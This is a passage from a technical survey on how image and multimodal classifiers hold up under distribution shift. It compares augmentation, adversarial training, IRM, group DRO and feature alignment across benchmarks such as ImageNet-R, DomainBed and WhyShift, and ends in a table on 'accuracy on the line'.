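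Adversarially trained models had positive effective robustness on this test, averaging 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on YTBB-Robust. This means they lost less accuracy from the single frame to the group of frames than their single-frame accuracy predicted. But their single-frame accuracy was also lower. Among versions of ResNet-50, which can be compared with the same network without adversarial training, relative robustness averaged −8.5 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and −0.7 on YTBB-Robust. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, the ordinary network would usually have been the better choice for someone who wanted correct answers throughout a video.

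EfficientNet-L2 was the main exception among the highly accurate models, with effective robustness of 2.4 and 7.4 points on the two datasets. Its training used Noisy Student, a method in which one model labels extra images and another learns from those labels. The study did not separate the effect of this method from that of the extra images.

### The bend in ImageNet-A

ImageNet-A consists of unmodified photographs from Flickr and other sites, selected because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. The images cover 200 classes, so random guessing would score 0.5%.

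Plotting accuracy on ImageNet-A against standard accuracy gives a line that bends sharply at ResNet-50's accuracy. Models below that level score close to random guessing on ImageNet-A, and above it each extra percentage point of standard accuracy brings at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. The line bends because the dataset was filtered to keep photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong. Weaker models tend to fail on the same photographs, while stronger models can correct many of the mistakes. Taori and colleagues mention a similar case in language. When SWAG, a filtered test of common sense, came out, the best model scored 59%. Two months later a new model, BERT, scored 86%, about the same as a human expert.

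The trend in these results bends, so a single straight line would make every strong model look robust. Taori and colleagues instead fitted a separate line on each side of the bend, and by that measure robustness methods made little difference. In separate tests, Hendrycks and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix together, which raised its accuracy on ImageNet-A only from 2.2% to 3.9%. A larger network, ResNeXt-101, reached 10.2% with ordinary training and 45.4% after pretraining on a billion Instagram images.

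### Do synthetic tests predict natural robustness?

Taori and colleagues compared the non-standard models' robustness on synthetic tests with their effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The correlation was 0.24 for image corruptions, such as noise and blur, and −0.05 for adversarial perturbations, where 1 is a perfect linear relation and 0 is none. These results suggest that developers can't rely on tests with altered images to avoid the expensive work of collecting new photographs.

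The results varied with the shift. For corruptions, the correlation was about zero on ObjectNet, but 0.61 and 0.52 on single frames from the two video datasets. Some individual corruptions were better predictors than the average. Brightness, for example, had a correlation of 0.56 with ImageNetV2 in one version of the test.

Even when performance on a corruption is a good predictor of robustness to natural shifts, training on that corruption may be useless. A ResNet-50 trained on images of altered brightness had an effective robustness of −0.28 on ImageNetV2. Another model, trained on images with altered colour saturation, lost 1 point when the saturation of the test images changed, compared with 12 for an ordinary model. But on neighbouring video frames it lost 18 points, almost as many as the ordinary model's 19. Most models trained on one type of corruption weren't much more robust to other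 types either.

### More data and larger models

Extra data had given the most consistent gains, so Taori and colleagues tested whether quantity alone was responsible. They trained networks on random fractions of ImageNet, from a half down to a thirty-second. Smaller training sets lowered accuracy on both ImageNet and ImageNetV2, but the models stayed on the same line, so their effective robustness did not change. Training on only 500, 250 or 125 of the 1,000 classes gave the same result.

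These experiments only removed data from ImageNet, so they did not test the effect of adding different kinds of images. The quantity of data may start to matter only in datasets larger than ImageNet, once standard accuracy is close to its maximum.

Djolonga, Yung and colleagues (2020), in *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, instead scaled up the model and its training data. They first compared 39 models on 23 measures of robustness, and found that these measures were mostly correlated with each other and added little information beyond ImageNet accuracy. They then pretrained a large network, ResNet-101x3, on between 1 and 13 million images from the full ImageNet collection, and fine-tuned it on the standard classes. Going from the smallest dataset and shortest training run to the largest and longest cut the error rate on shifted images by about 20–30%, so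 an error rate of 40% would fall to around 30%. Using this network in place of a ResNet-50 cut the error rate by 5–20%.

Djolonga and colleagues describe these gains as larger than the gains on ImageNet itself. Taori and colleagues found a less encouraging result on ImageNetV2, one of the same test sets. A ResNet-101x3 they tested, pretrained on the full ImageNet collection, was 1.35 points below the line, so it lost slightly more accuracy on the new images than its high standard accuracy of 84.8% predicted. A developer who only wants fewer mistakes may not care about this shortfall, but it matters for deciding whether scale makes models robust or just better overall.

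Djolonga and colleagues also built a synthetic test by pasting objects onto plain backgrounds at controlled sizes, positions and angles. With more pretraining data, the networks' accuracy depended less on the object being large, central and upright.

They also found that some of the apparent fragility came from image preparation. Programs usually crop training images at random but crop test images at the centre, so objects appear at different sizes in training and testing. Choosing the best test resolution for each model, often with a little extra fine-tuning, considerably improved accuracy on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A. But choosing that resolution requires labelled examples of the shifted images, which a developer may not have.

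Models with much better natural robustness appeared soon afterwards. Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models*, looked for classifiers that scored at least 75% on ImageNet and kept at least 90% of that accuracy under natural shift. Of more than 200 models, only CLIP, ALIGN and BASIC did, and all three had been trained on hundreds of millions or billions of captioned images. Synthetic tests would have been a poor way to find them, since the successful version of CLIP kept 94% of its accuracy under natural shifts but 68% under synthetic ones, while EfficientNet-L2 kept 81% and 82%.

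### The case for augmentation

Hendrycks and colleagues disagreed with an early, 2019 version of Taori and colleagues' study, which covered only two natural shifts. They suspected that researchers were drawing general conclusions from too few datasets, and built several new ones.

ImageNet-R contains 30,000 renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, including paintings, cartoons, embroidery, origami and toys. ImageNet's collectors had told their workers to leave out paintings and drawings. A second dataset has 1,000 naturally blurry photographs from Flickr. A third has Google Street View images of shopfronts, sorted by type of business. For this dataset, models were trained on images taken in the United States, Mexico and Canada in 2019, then tested on images from a different year, camera or country.

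The table gives accuracies for some of the methods. The first column is for ordinary photographs of the 200 ImageNet-R classes. A dash means Hendrycks and colleagues give no result.

| Model | Ordinary photographs | ImageNet-R | Blurry photographs | Shopfronts in France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.1% | 36.1% | 41.3% | 43.3% |
| with stylised images | 91.1% | 41.5% | 43.3% | 40.7% |
| with AugMix | 92.9% | 41.1% | 45.6% | 44.6% |
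| with DeepAugment | 92.5% | 42.2% | 45.8% | 40.9% |
| with DeepAugment and AugMix | 92.0% | 46.8% | 48.3% | – |
| with adversarial training | 74.9% | 31.4% | 28.4% | – |
| pretrained on 10 times more labelled data | 93.0% | 37.2% | 45.2% | – |

DeepAugment and AugMix together raised accuracy on the renditions by 10.7 points without raising it on ordinary photographs, so a generally better classifier can't explain the gain. Pretraining on ten times as much labelled data, which the earlier results might have led people to favour, gained only about one point on the renditions. The combination also raised accuracy on real blurry photographs by 7 points, compared with about 20 on ImageNet-C's four types of simulated blur.

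On the shopfront images, by contrast, no augmentation helped much. Changing the camera or the year had little effect on any of the models, but accuracy fell from 72.8% to 43.3% on French shopfronts. AugMix raised it by about a point, while DeepAugment and the stylised images each lowered it by more than two. Hendrycks and colleagues note that French buildings and shop designs look noticeably different, and distorting the texture of American shopfronts doesn't make them look like French ones. In a further test on clothing, changes in size, viewpoint, zoom and how much of the garment was hidden lowered average precision from 77.6 to 55.1. None of the methods recovered much of this loss beyond what their better scores on the standard test would explain.

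Taori and colleagues then added ImageNet-R and DeepAugment to their study and confirmed the gain. DeepAugment with AugMix had an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R for a ResNeXt-101 and 10.2 for a ResNet-50. It had no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. Some models trained on Instagram images did even better on ImageNet-R, with up to 29.1 points, but Instagram is full of artwork and cartoons, so ImageNet-R may hardly have been a shift for those models.

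The link between synthetic and natural robustness was stronger on ImageNet-R for some methods. Robustness to corruptions had a correlation of only 0.35 with effective robustness on this dataset across all the non-standard models, but 0.76 for models with robustness methods other than adversarial training. A developer choosing between augmentations for a model that will be used on drawings could therefore learn something from ImageNet-C.

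The two groups' measurements agree well, and their remaining disagreement is mostly about emphasis. Hendrycks and colleagues showed that robustness methods can help on natural shifts, but they also write that no method they tested helped consistently, which is close to Taori and colleagues' conclusion. The best explanation is that a method helps when its alterations resemble the shift. DeepAugment and AugMix change texture and fine detail, as blur and embroidery do, but neither method supplies new buildings or viewpoints.

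*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) compares augmentations with ordinary training on corruptions, adversarial perturbations and datasets that mix photographs with drawings and other styles. Every augmentation that produced some images close to the originals outperformed ordinary training overall. DeepAugment did very well on ImageNet but poorly on CIFAR's small images, where its distortions left no images near the originals. An augmentation's strength therefore needs to suit the dataset as well as the expected shift.

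### Adversarial training and backgrounds

Results for adversarial training on ImageNet-R were mixed. The model that Hendrycks and colleagues tested did 4.7 points worse than an ordinary ResNet-50. Taori and colleagues found a better model, which combined adversarial training with layers that smooth out noise in the network's internal features. Its relative robustness was 5.7 points, a real improvement on a natural shift. Its effective robustness was much higher, at 22.7 points, because its low standard accuracy lowered the accuracy predicted for it on the shifted images.

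Adversarial training can be harmful under other shifts. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, showed why with a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker with a budget of $\varepsilon$ can change this sum by at most $\varepsilon \|\theta\|_q$, where $\theta$ is the list of weights and $q$ depends on how the attack's size is measured. For an $\ell_2$ budget, $\|\theta\|_q$ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

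Suppose an animal's shape and its background nearly always agree in the training data. If a model puts a weight of 1 on the shape, an attacker with an $\ell_2$ budget of $\varepsilon$ can move its output by $\varepsilon$. If it puts 0.5 on each feature, the attacker can move the output by only about $0.71\varepsilon$, since $\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 0.71$. Adversarial training therefore pushes the model to use the background too, even though it is a spurious cue. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, splitting the weight doesn't help, because the possible change in output depends on the sum of the weights, which is 1 in both cases. Using the background does help if that feature has a larger numerical scale, because a smaller weight on it then has the same effect.

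Moayeri and colleagues then tested 20 adversarially trained networks on five image datasets, including ObjectNet and Waterbirds. These networks relied more on backgrounds than ordinary ones did, and the effect was stronger for $\ell_2$ training, consistent with the linear model. Adversarial training can thus help a classifier recognise sketches but make it worse at recognising objects on unusual backgrounds, such as a cow on a beach.

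### What the study left out

Taori and colleagues tested only image classifiers, almost all on the ImageNet classes, and did not include shifts between demographic groups. Results may differ for other kinds of data. Hendrycks and colleagues point to earlier work on language tasks, in which models were already moderately robust to several natural shifts and the relationship between standard accuracy and accuracy under shift was less straightforward.

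Results may also differ when labelled data are scarce. Singh and colleagues applied newer fine-tuning methods to the animal photographs of iWildCam and the tissue images of Camelyon17, and counted a method as successful only if both effective and relative robustness were positive. On the tissue images, the methods often succeeded with the full set of roughly 302,000 training examples, but generally did not succeed consistently with about 3,000 or 15,000. The exception was a method that averages CLIP's weights from before and after fine-tuning, which was also the only one that clearly improved CLIP on the animal photographs.

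The study also left out two of the main families of robustness methods. It included no models trained by distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the loss on the worst-off group, because Taori and colleagues knew of none trained on ImageNet. It included no domain generalization methods either. These use training data from several known sources, such as different hospitals or cameras, and try to learn what stays the same between them. Most ImageNet models are trained on a single pool of photographs with no record of such differences, which gives these methods much less to learn from.

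## Does training across several domains beat ordinary training?

Unlike ordinary training, domain generalization methods use information about which domain each training example came from. They aim for high accuracy in a domain that supplied no training data, not even unlabelled images.

In most large comparisons, the methods that use this record do little better than ordinary training. The clearest exceptions are cases where the developer knows beforehand which kinds of examples the model is likely to get wrong.

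### Invariant risk minimisation

Suppose cows stand on grass in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of those from another. The link between grass and cows varies, which is a reason to distrust it, but the link between a cow's shape and its label is the same in both countries. Arjovsky and colleagues designed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) to find features like shape, whose link to the label does not change across domains.

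They illustrate the idea with a small numerical problem, in which a model must predict $Y$ from one of its causes, $X_1$, and one of its effects, $X_2$:

$$X_1 = \text{noise}(\sigma^2), \qquad Y = X_1 + \text{noise}(\sigma^2), \qquad X_2 = Y + \text{noise}(1)$$

The brackets give the variance of each noise term, and $\sigma^2$ differs between domains. The best prediction from both variables is $0.09X_1 + 0.91X_2$ where $\sigma^2$ is 10, and $0.05X_1 + 0.95X_2$ where it is 20. But the best prediction from $X_1$ alone is $X_1$ in both domains. A model that uses $X_2$ does better in training, since $X_2$ is nearly a copy of $Y$, but it fails badly if something else starts to control $X_2$. If someone fixed $X_2$ at a million, the first formula's predictions would be off by about 900,000.

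IRM splits the model into a network $\Phi$, which turns an input into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into a prediction. If $R^e$ is the average loss in domain $e$, the objective is

$$\min_{\Phi, w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \;\text{ for every } e$$

The constraint requires $w$ to be the best classifier for those features in each domain separately. Using both $X_1$ and $X_2$ as features violates it, because the best weights differ between the domains.

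Enforcing the constraint exactly would mean solving a separate training problem for every domain at each step. The practical version replaces it with a penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \, \big\| \nabla_{w|w=1.0} \, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big]$$

Here $\Phi$ produces the prediction itself, and $w$, fixed at 1, is a single number that multiplies it. The gradient measures how quickly the loss in domain $e$ would change if $w$ moved slightly from 1. It is zero when making all the predictions slightly more or less extreme would not reduce the loss in that domain. The developer chooses $\lambda$, which sets the weight of the penalty relative to the training loss.

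IRM outperformed ordinary training on Colored MNIST, where the link between colour and label differs between the two training domains and reverses in the test domain. It scored 66.9% on the test domain, compared with 17.1% for ordinary training and a maximum of 75% for a model that uses only shape. On the training domains, it scored 70.8%, compared with 87.4% for ordinary training.

### Group DRO

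Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss on whichever group of training examples has the highest loss:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{g} \; \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

where $n_g$ is the number of examples in group $g$. The developer first divides the training data into groups. During training, the program keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high losses, and updates the model using the weighted loss. This protects against any new mix of the same groups, because the average loss on a mix can't be higher than the loss on its worst group. If a model's loss is 0.2 at one hospital and 0.5 at another, no combination of their patients can push it above 0.5.

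A third hospital could still raise it, so the choice of groups matters. In domain generalization the groups are usually the training domains. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under some technical conditions, minimising the worst loss across domains is equivalent to minimising a weighted average of the domains' losses. In their numerical example, every such average still favours $X_2$. Colored MNIST has the same problem, since colour is the better cue in both training domains. A developer who knew about the colour could instead use a separate group for each combination of colour and label.

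### Feature alignment

CORAL, short for correlation alignment, trains a network so that its internal features have similar statistics in different domains. *Deep CORAL* describes the version for neural networks. For two domains $S$ and $T$ and $d$ features, *Deep CORAL* (2016) defines the loss

$$\ell_{\text{CORAL}} = \frac{1}{4d^2} \, \| C_S - C_T \|_F^2$$

The covariance matrices $C_S$ and $C_T$ record how much each feature varies and how strongly each pair of features varies together. The double bars with an $F$ mean squaring every entry of the difference and adding the results. Suppose there are two features, each with a variance of 1 in both domains, but their covariance is 0.8 in one domain and 0.2 in the other. Two entries then differ by 0.6, so the loss is $0.72/16 = 0.045$.

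A network could reduce this loss to zero by giving every image the same features, but those features would be useless for classification. *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) therefore recommends minimising it together with the ordinary classification loss. The original method aligns the training data with unlabelled images from where the model will be used. Domain generalization has no such images, so the program aligns the training domains with one another.

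Alignment can also remove useful information. If one hospital sees many more tumours than another, a good tumour detector should produce different feature statistics at the two hospitals, and CORAL penalises that difference.

### DomainBed

By 2020 researchers had published dozens of such methods but tested them with different datasets, networks and tuning procedures. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a common test called DomainBed. Its first version had nine algorithms and seven image datasets, and a later version added more algorithms.

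The datasets include Colored MNIST, rotated digits, the camera-trap photographs of Beery and colleagues, and PACS, which has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. For each dataset, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz hid each domain in turn, trained on the rest, and measured accuracy on the hidden one. They tried 20 random choices of hyperparameters for each algorithm. Hyperparameters are the settings that a developer fixes before training, such as $\lambda$ in IRM. They ran the whole study three times, which required training 45,900 networks.

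The table gives average accuracy on the hidden domains across all seven datasets, under three rules for choosing among the 20 candidates.

| Algorithm | Validation on training domains | Leave one domain out | Validation on test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
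| MMD (another form of alignment) | 66.8% | 64.7% | 69.4% |
| DANN (adversarial alignment) | 66.4% | 61.2% | 68.2% |
| C-DANN (the same, class by class) | 66.1% | 61.1% | 68.7% |
| Mixup (blends images across domains) | 67.1% | 63.6% | 69.0% |
| MLDG (simulates new domains in training) | 66.8% | 64.2% | 69.1% |

No algorithm beat ordinary training by more than a point on average under any of the rules. Some differences on individual datasets were larger, but most of these also favoured ordinary training. On DomainNet, a large collection of photographs and drawings, ordinary training scored 41.2% with validation on the training domains, compared with 35.7% for IRM and 33.7% for group DRO. On the camera-trap images, MMD scored 49.3% and ordinary training 47.2%, but MMD's standard error was 1.4 points.

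Ordinary training also beat the best published results on four datasets. On PACS, for example, it scored 85.7%, compared with the previous best of 84.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that the improvement came from their larger network, strong data augmentation and careful tuning. Other methods might improve with the same changes, so they don't claim to have refuted the earlier work. But the result suggests that many published gains came from comparisons with weak baselines.

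### Choosing a model without target data

A developer normally tries several hyperparameter settings and keeps the model that does best on held-out examples from the same source as the test data. In domain generalization there are no such examples, so the developer has to use a substitute.

One way to choose a model is to hold out part of each training domain and pick the model with the highest accuracy on those examples. This assumes that the new domain will resemble the old ones. Another way is to leave out each training domain in turn, train on the others, and choose the hyperparameters that work best on average across the left-out domains. DomainBed's third rule uses labelled examples from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call it an oracle and don't consider it a valid way to compare methods, because a real developer wouldn't have those labels.

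On Colored MNIST, IRM's advantage over ordinary training depended on the model-selection rule. With the oracle, IRM scored 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. With validation on the training domains, IRM scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%. These scores are averages over three domains, each of which DomainBed holds out in turn, so they aren't comparable with the single-domain scores of Arjovsky and colleagues.

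This happens because a model that uses colour is right 80–90% of the time in the two original training domains, while a model that uses only shape can't exceed 75%. If the 20 candidates include both kinds, validation on those domains will choose the one that uses colour. The rule therefore discards the model that IRM was meant to produce. Leaving out a domain doesn't solve the problem, because it leaves only one domain for training and IRM has nothing to compare it with.

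IRM's small lead over ordinary training in the table's oracle column also depends on Colored MNIST. Without that dataset, IRM's average would be 69.0%, compared with 70.7% for ordinary training. Few real datasets have a spurious cue as strong as Colored MNIST's, and researchers dispute whether the usual benchmarks test such cues at all.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a domain generalization method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its hyperparameters. Any such rule needs its own assumption about how the new domain relates to the old ones.

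### Why IRM needs many domains

Even with ideal hyperparameters and unlimited data, IRM can fail because it has too few domains to compare. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed a model with two kinds of feature:

$$z_c \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_c,\; \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_e,\; \sigma_e^2 I)$$

The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. The features $z_c$ relate to the label in the same way in every domain, as an animal's shape does, while the $d_e$ environmental features $z_e$ relate to it in a way that changes between domains, as the background does. Each kind of feature follows a bell curve around an average that depends on the label.

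Suppose there are two environmental features, a grass score and a brightness score, each with variance 1. In the first training domain, cows average 0.9 for grass and 0.3 for brightness. In the second, they average 0.3 for grass and 0.9 for brightness. For camels, the averages are the negatives of these. Neither score has a stable relation to the label, so IRM should use neither. But the sum of the two scores averages 1.2 for cows and −1.2 for camels in both domains, and its variance is also the same in both. The sum therefore meets IRM's constraint, and using it lowers the training loss.

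Suppose that cows in a new domain average −0.9 for grass and 0.3 for brightness. The sum is then −0.6, which points to the wrong animal. If this domain had been in the training data, IRM could have detected the problem, because no combination of the two scores works equally well in all three domains.

Each training domain generally adds one equation that a misleading combination of environmental features must satisfy, and the combination has $d_e$ weights to adjust, one per feature. When the model's features are linear, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that IRM finds the right predictor if there are more than $d_e$ domains. With $d_e$ domains or fewer, its best solution relies on environmental features, except in unusual cases. Colored MNIST has only one environmental feature, colour, so two domains are enough. A photograph may have hundreds, while the datasets in DomainBed have three to six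 domains.

For non-linear networks, more training domains may not help unless they cover nearly all the conditions the model will face. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that ignores environmental features for inputs similar to the training data but uses them for all other inputs. When there are many environmental features, the predictor ignores them on almost all the training examples, so the IRM penalty is tiny. In a sufficiently different domain, it uses them on almost all the examples and behaves like a predictor from ordinary training. This proves that IRM's objective can't rule out such a predictor, though actual training might not find it.

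Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) show in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the practical version of IRM can also miss the right features, even on very simple problems modelled on IRM's own motivating examples, and then do worse than ordinary training in new domains. They found it extremely sensitive to which examples are in the training sample.

### Are simple augmentations better?

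*An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared 26 algorithms on 168 pairs of training and test sets, using more than 100,000 models. Many of the pairs combined several shifts. For example, an object's colour might predict its shape in training but not in testing, and the test images might also have backgrounds absent from training.

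Jeon and colleagues created these combinations by selecting images of subjects such as simple shapes, faces and clothing from five datasets with labelled attributes. They also used three datasets with natural shifts: camera-trap photographs, satellite images and the tissue images of Camelyon17. The table gives the average accuracy of some of the methods, both with networks trained from scratch and with networks pretrained on ImageNet.

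| Method | Constructed shifts, from scratch | Constructed shifts, pretrained | Natural shifts, from scratch | Natural shifts, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet-18 | 62.4% | 81.5% | 53.9% | 61.6% |
| Four augmentations (average) | 69.8% | 83.7% | 51.2% | 68.3% |
| Group DRO | 63.3% | 81.2% | 48.2% | 64.4% |
| IRM | 59.8% | 80.3% | 39.5% | 57.9% |
| CausIRL-C (a newer invariance method) | 64.2% | 82.0% | 54.4% | 68.1% |
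| ADA (adds adversarial images) | 63.0% | 80.2% | 52.9% | 69.7% |

Jeon and colleagues conclude that simple augmentations, such as random changes of colour and angle, perform best overall on both synthetic and real-world datasets. The figures support this for the constructed shifts but less clearly for the natural ones. When they trained networks from scratch on the natural datasets, all four augmentations scored below the plain network, although the average gap of 2.7 points was not much larger than the standard errors. With pretraining, all four scored above it, but ADA and CausIRL-C did about as well.

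IRM did worse, scoring below the plain network in all four columns. Pretraining raised every method's average, usually by more than switching methods did.

Spurious cues were the hardest kind of shift, and adding another shift to them barely lowered accuracy further. Methods that helped with one kind of shift also tended to help with others, even when designed for only one.

An earlier comparison, *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2022), also found that pretraining and augmentation often helped. The best method varied with the dataset and the shift, so a developer can't tell from a high average which method to use for a particular problem.

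### Video, sound and motor faults

In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary training with eight newer methods that combine several types of input, such as video and audio. Their benchmark, MMDG-Bench, has six datasets and 95 tasks, and they trained 7,402 networks. They tuned every method the same way and chose hyperparameters by validation on the training domains.

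They conclude that the specialised methods offer only marginal gains. The table shows the figures for four settings, with the best specialised method in each. The last column estimates what is achievable, using a model trained on data from the target domain.

| Task | Ordinary training | Best specialised method | Trained on target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen actions, new kitchen (video and audio) | 59.8% | 64.9% (MBCD) | 71.1% |
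| Actions by humans, animals and cartoons (video and audio) | 68.9% | 71.0% (MOOSA) | 92.8% |
| Motor faults, new operating conditions (vibration and sound) | 69.9% | 78.2% (MOOSA) | 99.9% |
| Sentiment, new dataset (video, audio and text) | 65.6% | 66.6% (MOOSA) | 75.2% |

"Marginal" fairly describes the second and fourth rows. In the second, the 2-point gain is about as large as the variation between training runs with different random seeds. But the best method removed more than a quarter of the errors on motor faults and closed almost half the gap to the target-trained model in the kitchens, and a developer would care about improvements of that size.

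It is hard to know in advance which method to choose. MBCD, the best method in the kitchens, came last on motor faults, slightly below ordinary training. The winner in the table is picked after the test results are known, which favours the specialised methods.

MOOSA is a stronger counterexample to the verdict. It trains the network on extra tasks, such as reconstructing one type of input from another, and it beat ordinary training in all four settings. But when Dong and colleagues replaced the convolutional networks with transformers, a newer design, MOOSA scored about a point below ordinary training on both action datasets. The best method they tried with transformers beat ordinary training by 0.7 points on the kitchen dataset and 1.5 on the other.

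Adding another training domain usually helped more than changing the method. With ordinary training, which ignores the domain each example came from, adding a second kitchen raised average accuracy from 51.3% to 59.8%, a larger gain than MBCD then added. For motor faults, training on three operating conditions instead of one raised average accuracy from 42.6% to 69.9%. The extra domains also supplied more examples, so variety may not account for the whole gain.

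### Tabular data

The case for invariance seems stronger for tables of named variables, such as age, education and income, because people can often judge which variables are causes. But a cause's effect can differ between places, which is a form of concept shift. For example, the same education and job may bring a much higher income in one state than in another.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, tested 86,000 model configurations on natural shifts in five tabular datasets and released a benchmark called WhyShift. The most common shifts they found in this data were changes in how inputs relate to outcomes. If the same inputs lead to different outcomes in a new place, reweighting the old examples cannot reveal the new relation. The developer needs labelled data from the new place, or additional variables that explain the difference.

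Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested the causal approach in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?* on 16 prediction tasks in areas such as health, employment and education. For each task, they selected the variables that plausibly cause the outcome. On every task, models that used all the variables were more accurate than models that used only the causes, in both the original domain and the new one. Using only the causes also didn't reduce the drop in accuracy between the two domains. Methods that automatically search for invariant relations did no better than standard models trained on the selected causes.

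This is consistent with the example with $X_1$ and $X_2$, where using an effect to make predictions is disastrous if something else starts to determine it. The 16 tasks evidently had no changes that extreme, and the non-causal variables remained useful in the new domains. Dropping these variables protects against such a shift but reduces accuracy, and the shift may never happen.

### When the groups are known

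Group DRO gets its best results on problems where the developer can name the spurious cue and annotate it in the training data. The shift then changes only how common each combination of cue and label is. Researchers call this subpopulation shift, and it is the kind of shift that group DRO's guarantee covers.

Sagawa and colleagues tested three such problems. In Waterbirds, the cue is the background. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the task is to recognise blond hair and the cue is gender, since only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures show blond men. In MultiNLI, the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The cue is a negation such as "never", which often appears in contradictions. The table compares group DRO with their best ordinary models.

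| Dataset | Ordinary training, worst group | Group DRO, worst group | Ordinary training, average | Group DRO, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 86.0% | 97.3% | 93.2% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 88.3% | 94.8% | 91.8% |
| MultiNLI | 66.0% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 81.4% |

The method lowers average accuracy by 1 to 4 points but raises accuracy on the worst group by 12 to 47 points. In DomainBed, however, it lowered average accuracy by 0.5 to 2 points. The groups there were the training domains, and the test domain was not a mix of them.

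Group DRO needed extra precautions to reach these figures. A large network can learn to classify every training example correctly, which brings the loss close to zero in all the groups. Training then has almost no loss left to reduce in the worst group, even if the network has only memorised that group's examples. Without the extra precautions, group DRO scored 41.1% on the worst group in CelebA, the same as ordinary training.

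Sagawa and colleagues fixed this by stopping training early, or by adding a strong penalty on large weights, so that the network could no longer fit every training example. It then has to get some examples wrong, and the objective determines which ones. With the weight penalty, ordinary training scored 21.3% on the worst group of Waterbirds because its errors fell on the rare examples, while group DRO scored 84.6%.

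Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, tested how far such gains extend. They trained over 10,000 models with 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. To separate different kinds of subpopulation shift, they divide an input into core features $x_{\text{core}}$, such as the bird, and attributes $a$, such as its background:

$$p(y|x) = \frac{p(x_{\text{core}}|y)}{p(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{p(a|y, x_{\text{core}})}{p(a|x_{\text{core}})} \cdot p(y)$$

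Suppose a bird's shape is ambiguous, so the first and last terms together give a 50% probability that it is a waterbird. If 95% of such waterbirds and 5% of such landbirds appear over water, then half of all these birds do. The middle term for a water background is therefore $0.95/0.5 = 1.9$, which raises the probability to 95%. Where the background is uninformative, this term should be 1, leaving the probability at 50%.

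A spurious cue distorts the middle term in this way. An attribute that is rare in the training data can also distort that term, while a shortage of one class distorts $p(y)$. Some attributes may be missing from training altogether, as when a bird appears against a kind of background the model has never encountered. Yang and colleagues found that existing algorithms improved worst-group accuracy for some of these four kinds of shift, but not for others. A developer therefore needs to know which kind of shift to expect, as well as which groups are at risk.

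The successful algorithms also relied on group labels in the validation data, which can be expensive to collect. Yang and colleagues found that choosing the model with the highest accuracy on its worst class worked surprisingly well and required only the ordinary labels. They also found a tradeoff between worst-group accuracy and worst-case precision, the lowest share of correct predictions among the cases a model assigns to any one class. A model chosen only for its worst-group accuracy may therefore raise many false alarms.

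## Why does accuracy under shift follow standard accuracy?

Models' accuracy on ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of ImageNet's test set, fell almost exactly on a line when plotted against their standard accuracy. Few robustness methods moved a model off that line. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the same pattern appears with other data and kinds of model. It often does, and researchers now call the pattern accuracy on the line.

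Earlier theory gave little reason to expect such regularity. It limits the gap between the two accuracies of a model $f$ to some distance $d$ between the training distribution $D$ and the shifted distribution $D'$:

$$|\text{acc}_D(f) - \text{acc}_{D'}(f)| \le d(D, D')$$

If the distance is 0.2, a model with 90% standard accuracy could score anywhere from 70% to 100% under shift, so two such models could differ by 30 points and still satisfy the bound.

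### How closely models follow the line

Miller and colleagues evaluated more than 3,000 models, including convolutional networks, transformers and much older methods such as logistic regression and nearest neighbours. They plotted each model's accuracy under shift against its standard accuracy on a probit scale, which stretches the ends of the range much as the logit scale does. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation that a straight line explains.

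| Training data | Shifted test data | $R^2$ | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 (a repeat of the dataset) | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 (same classes, pictures from ImageNet) | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | Simulated fog | 0.990 | 790 |
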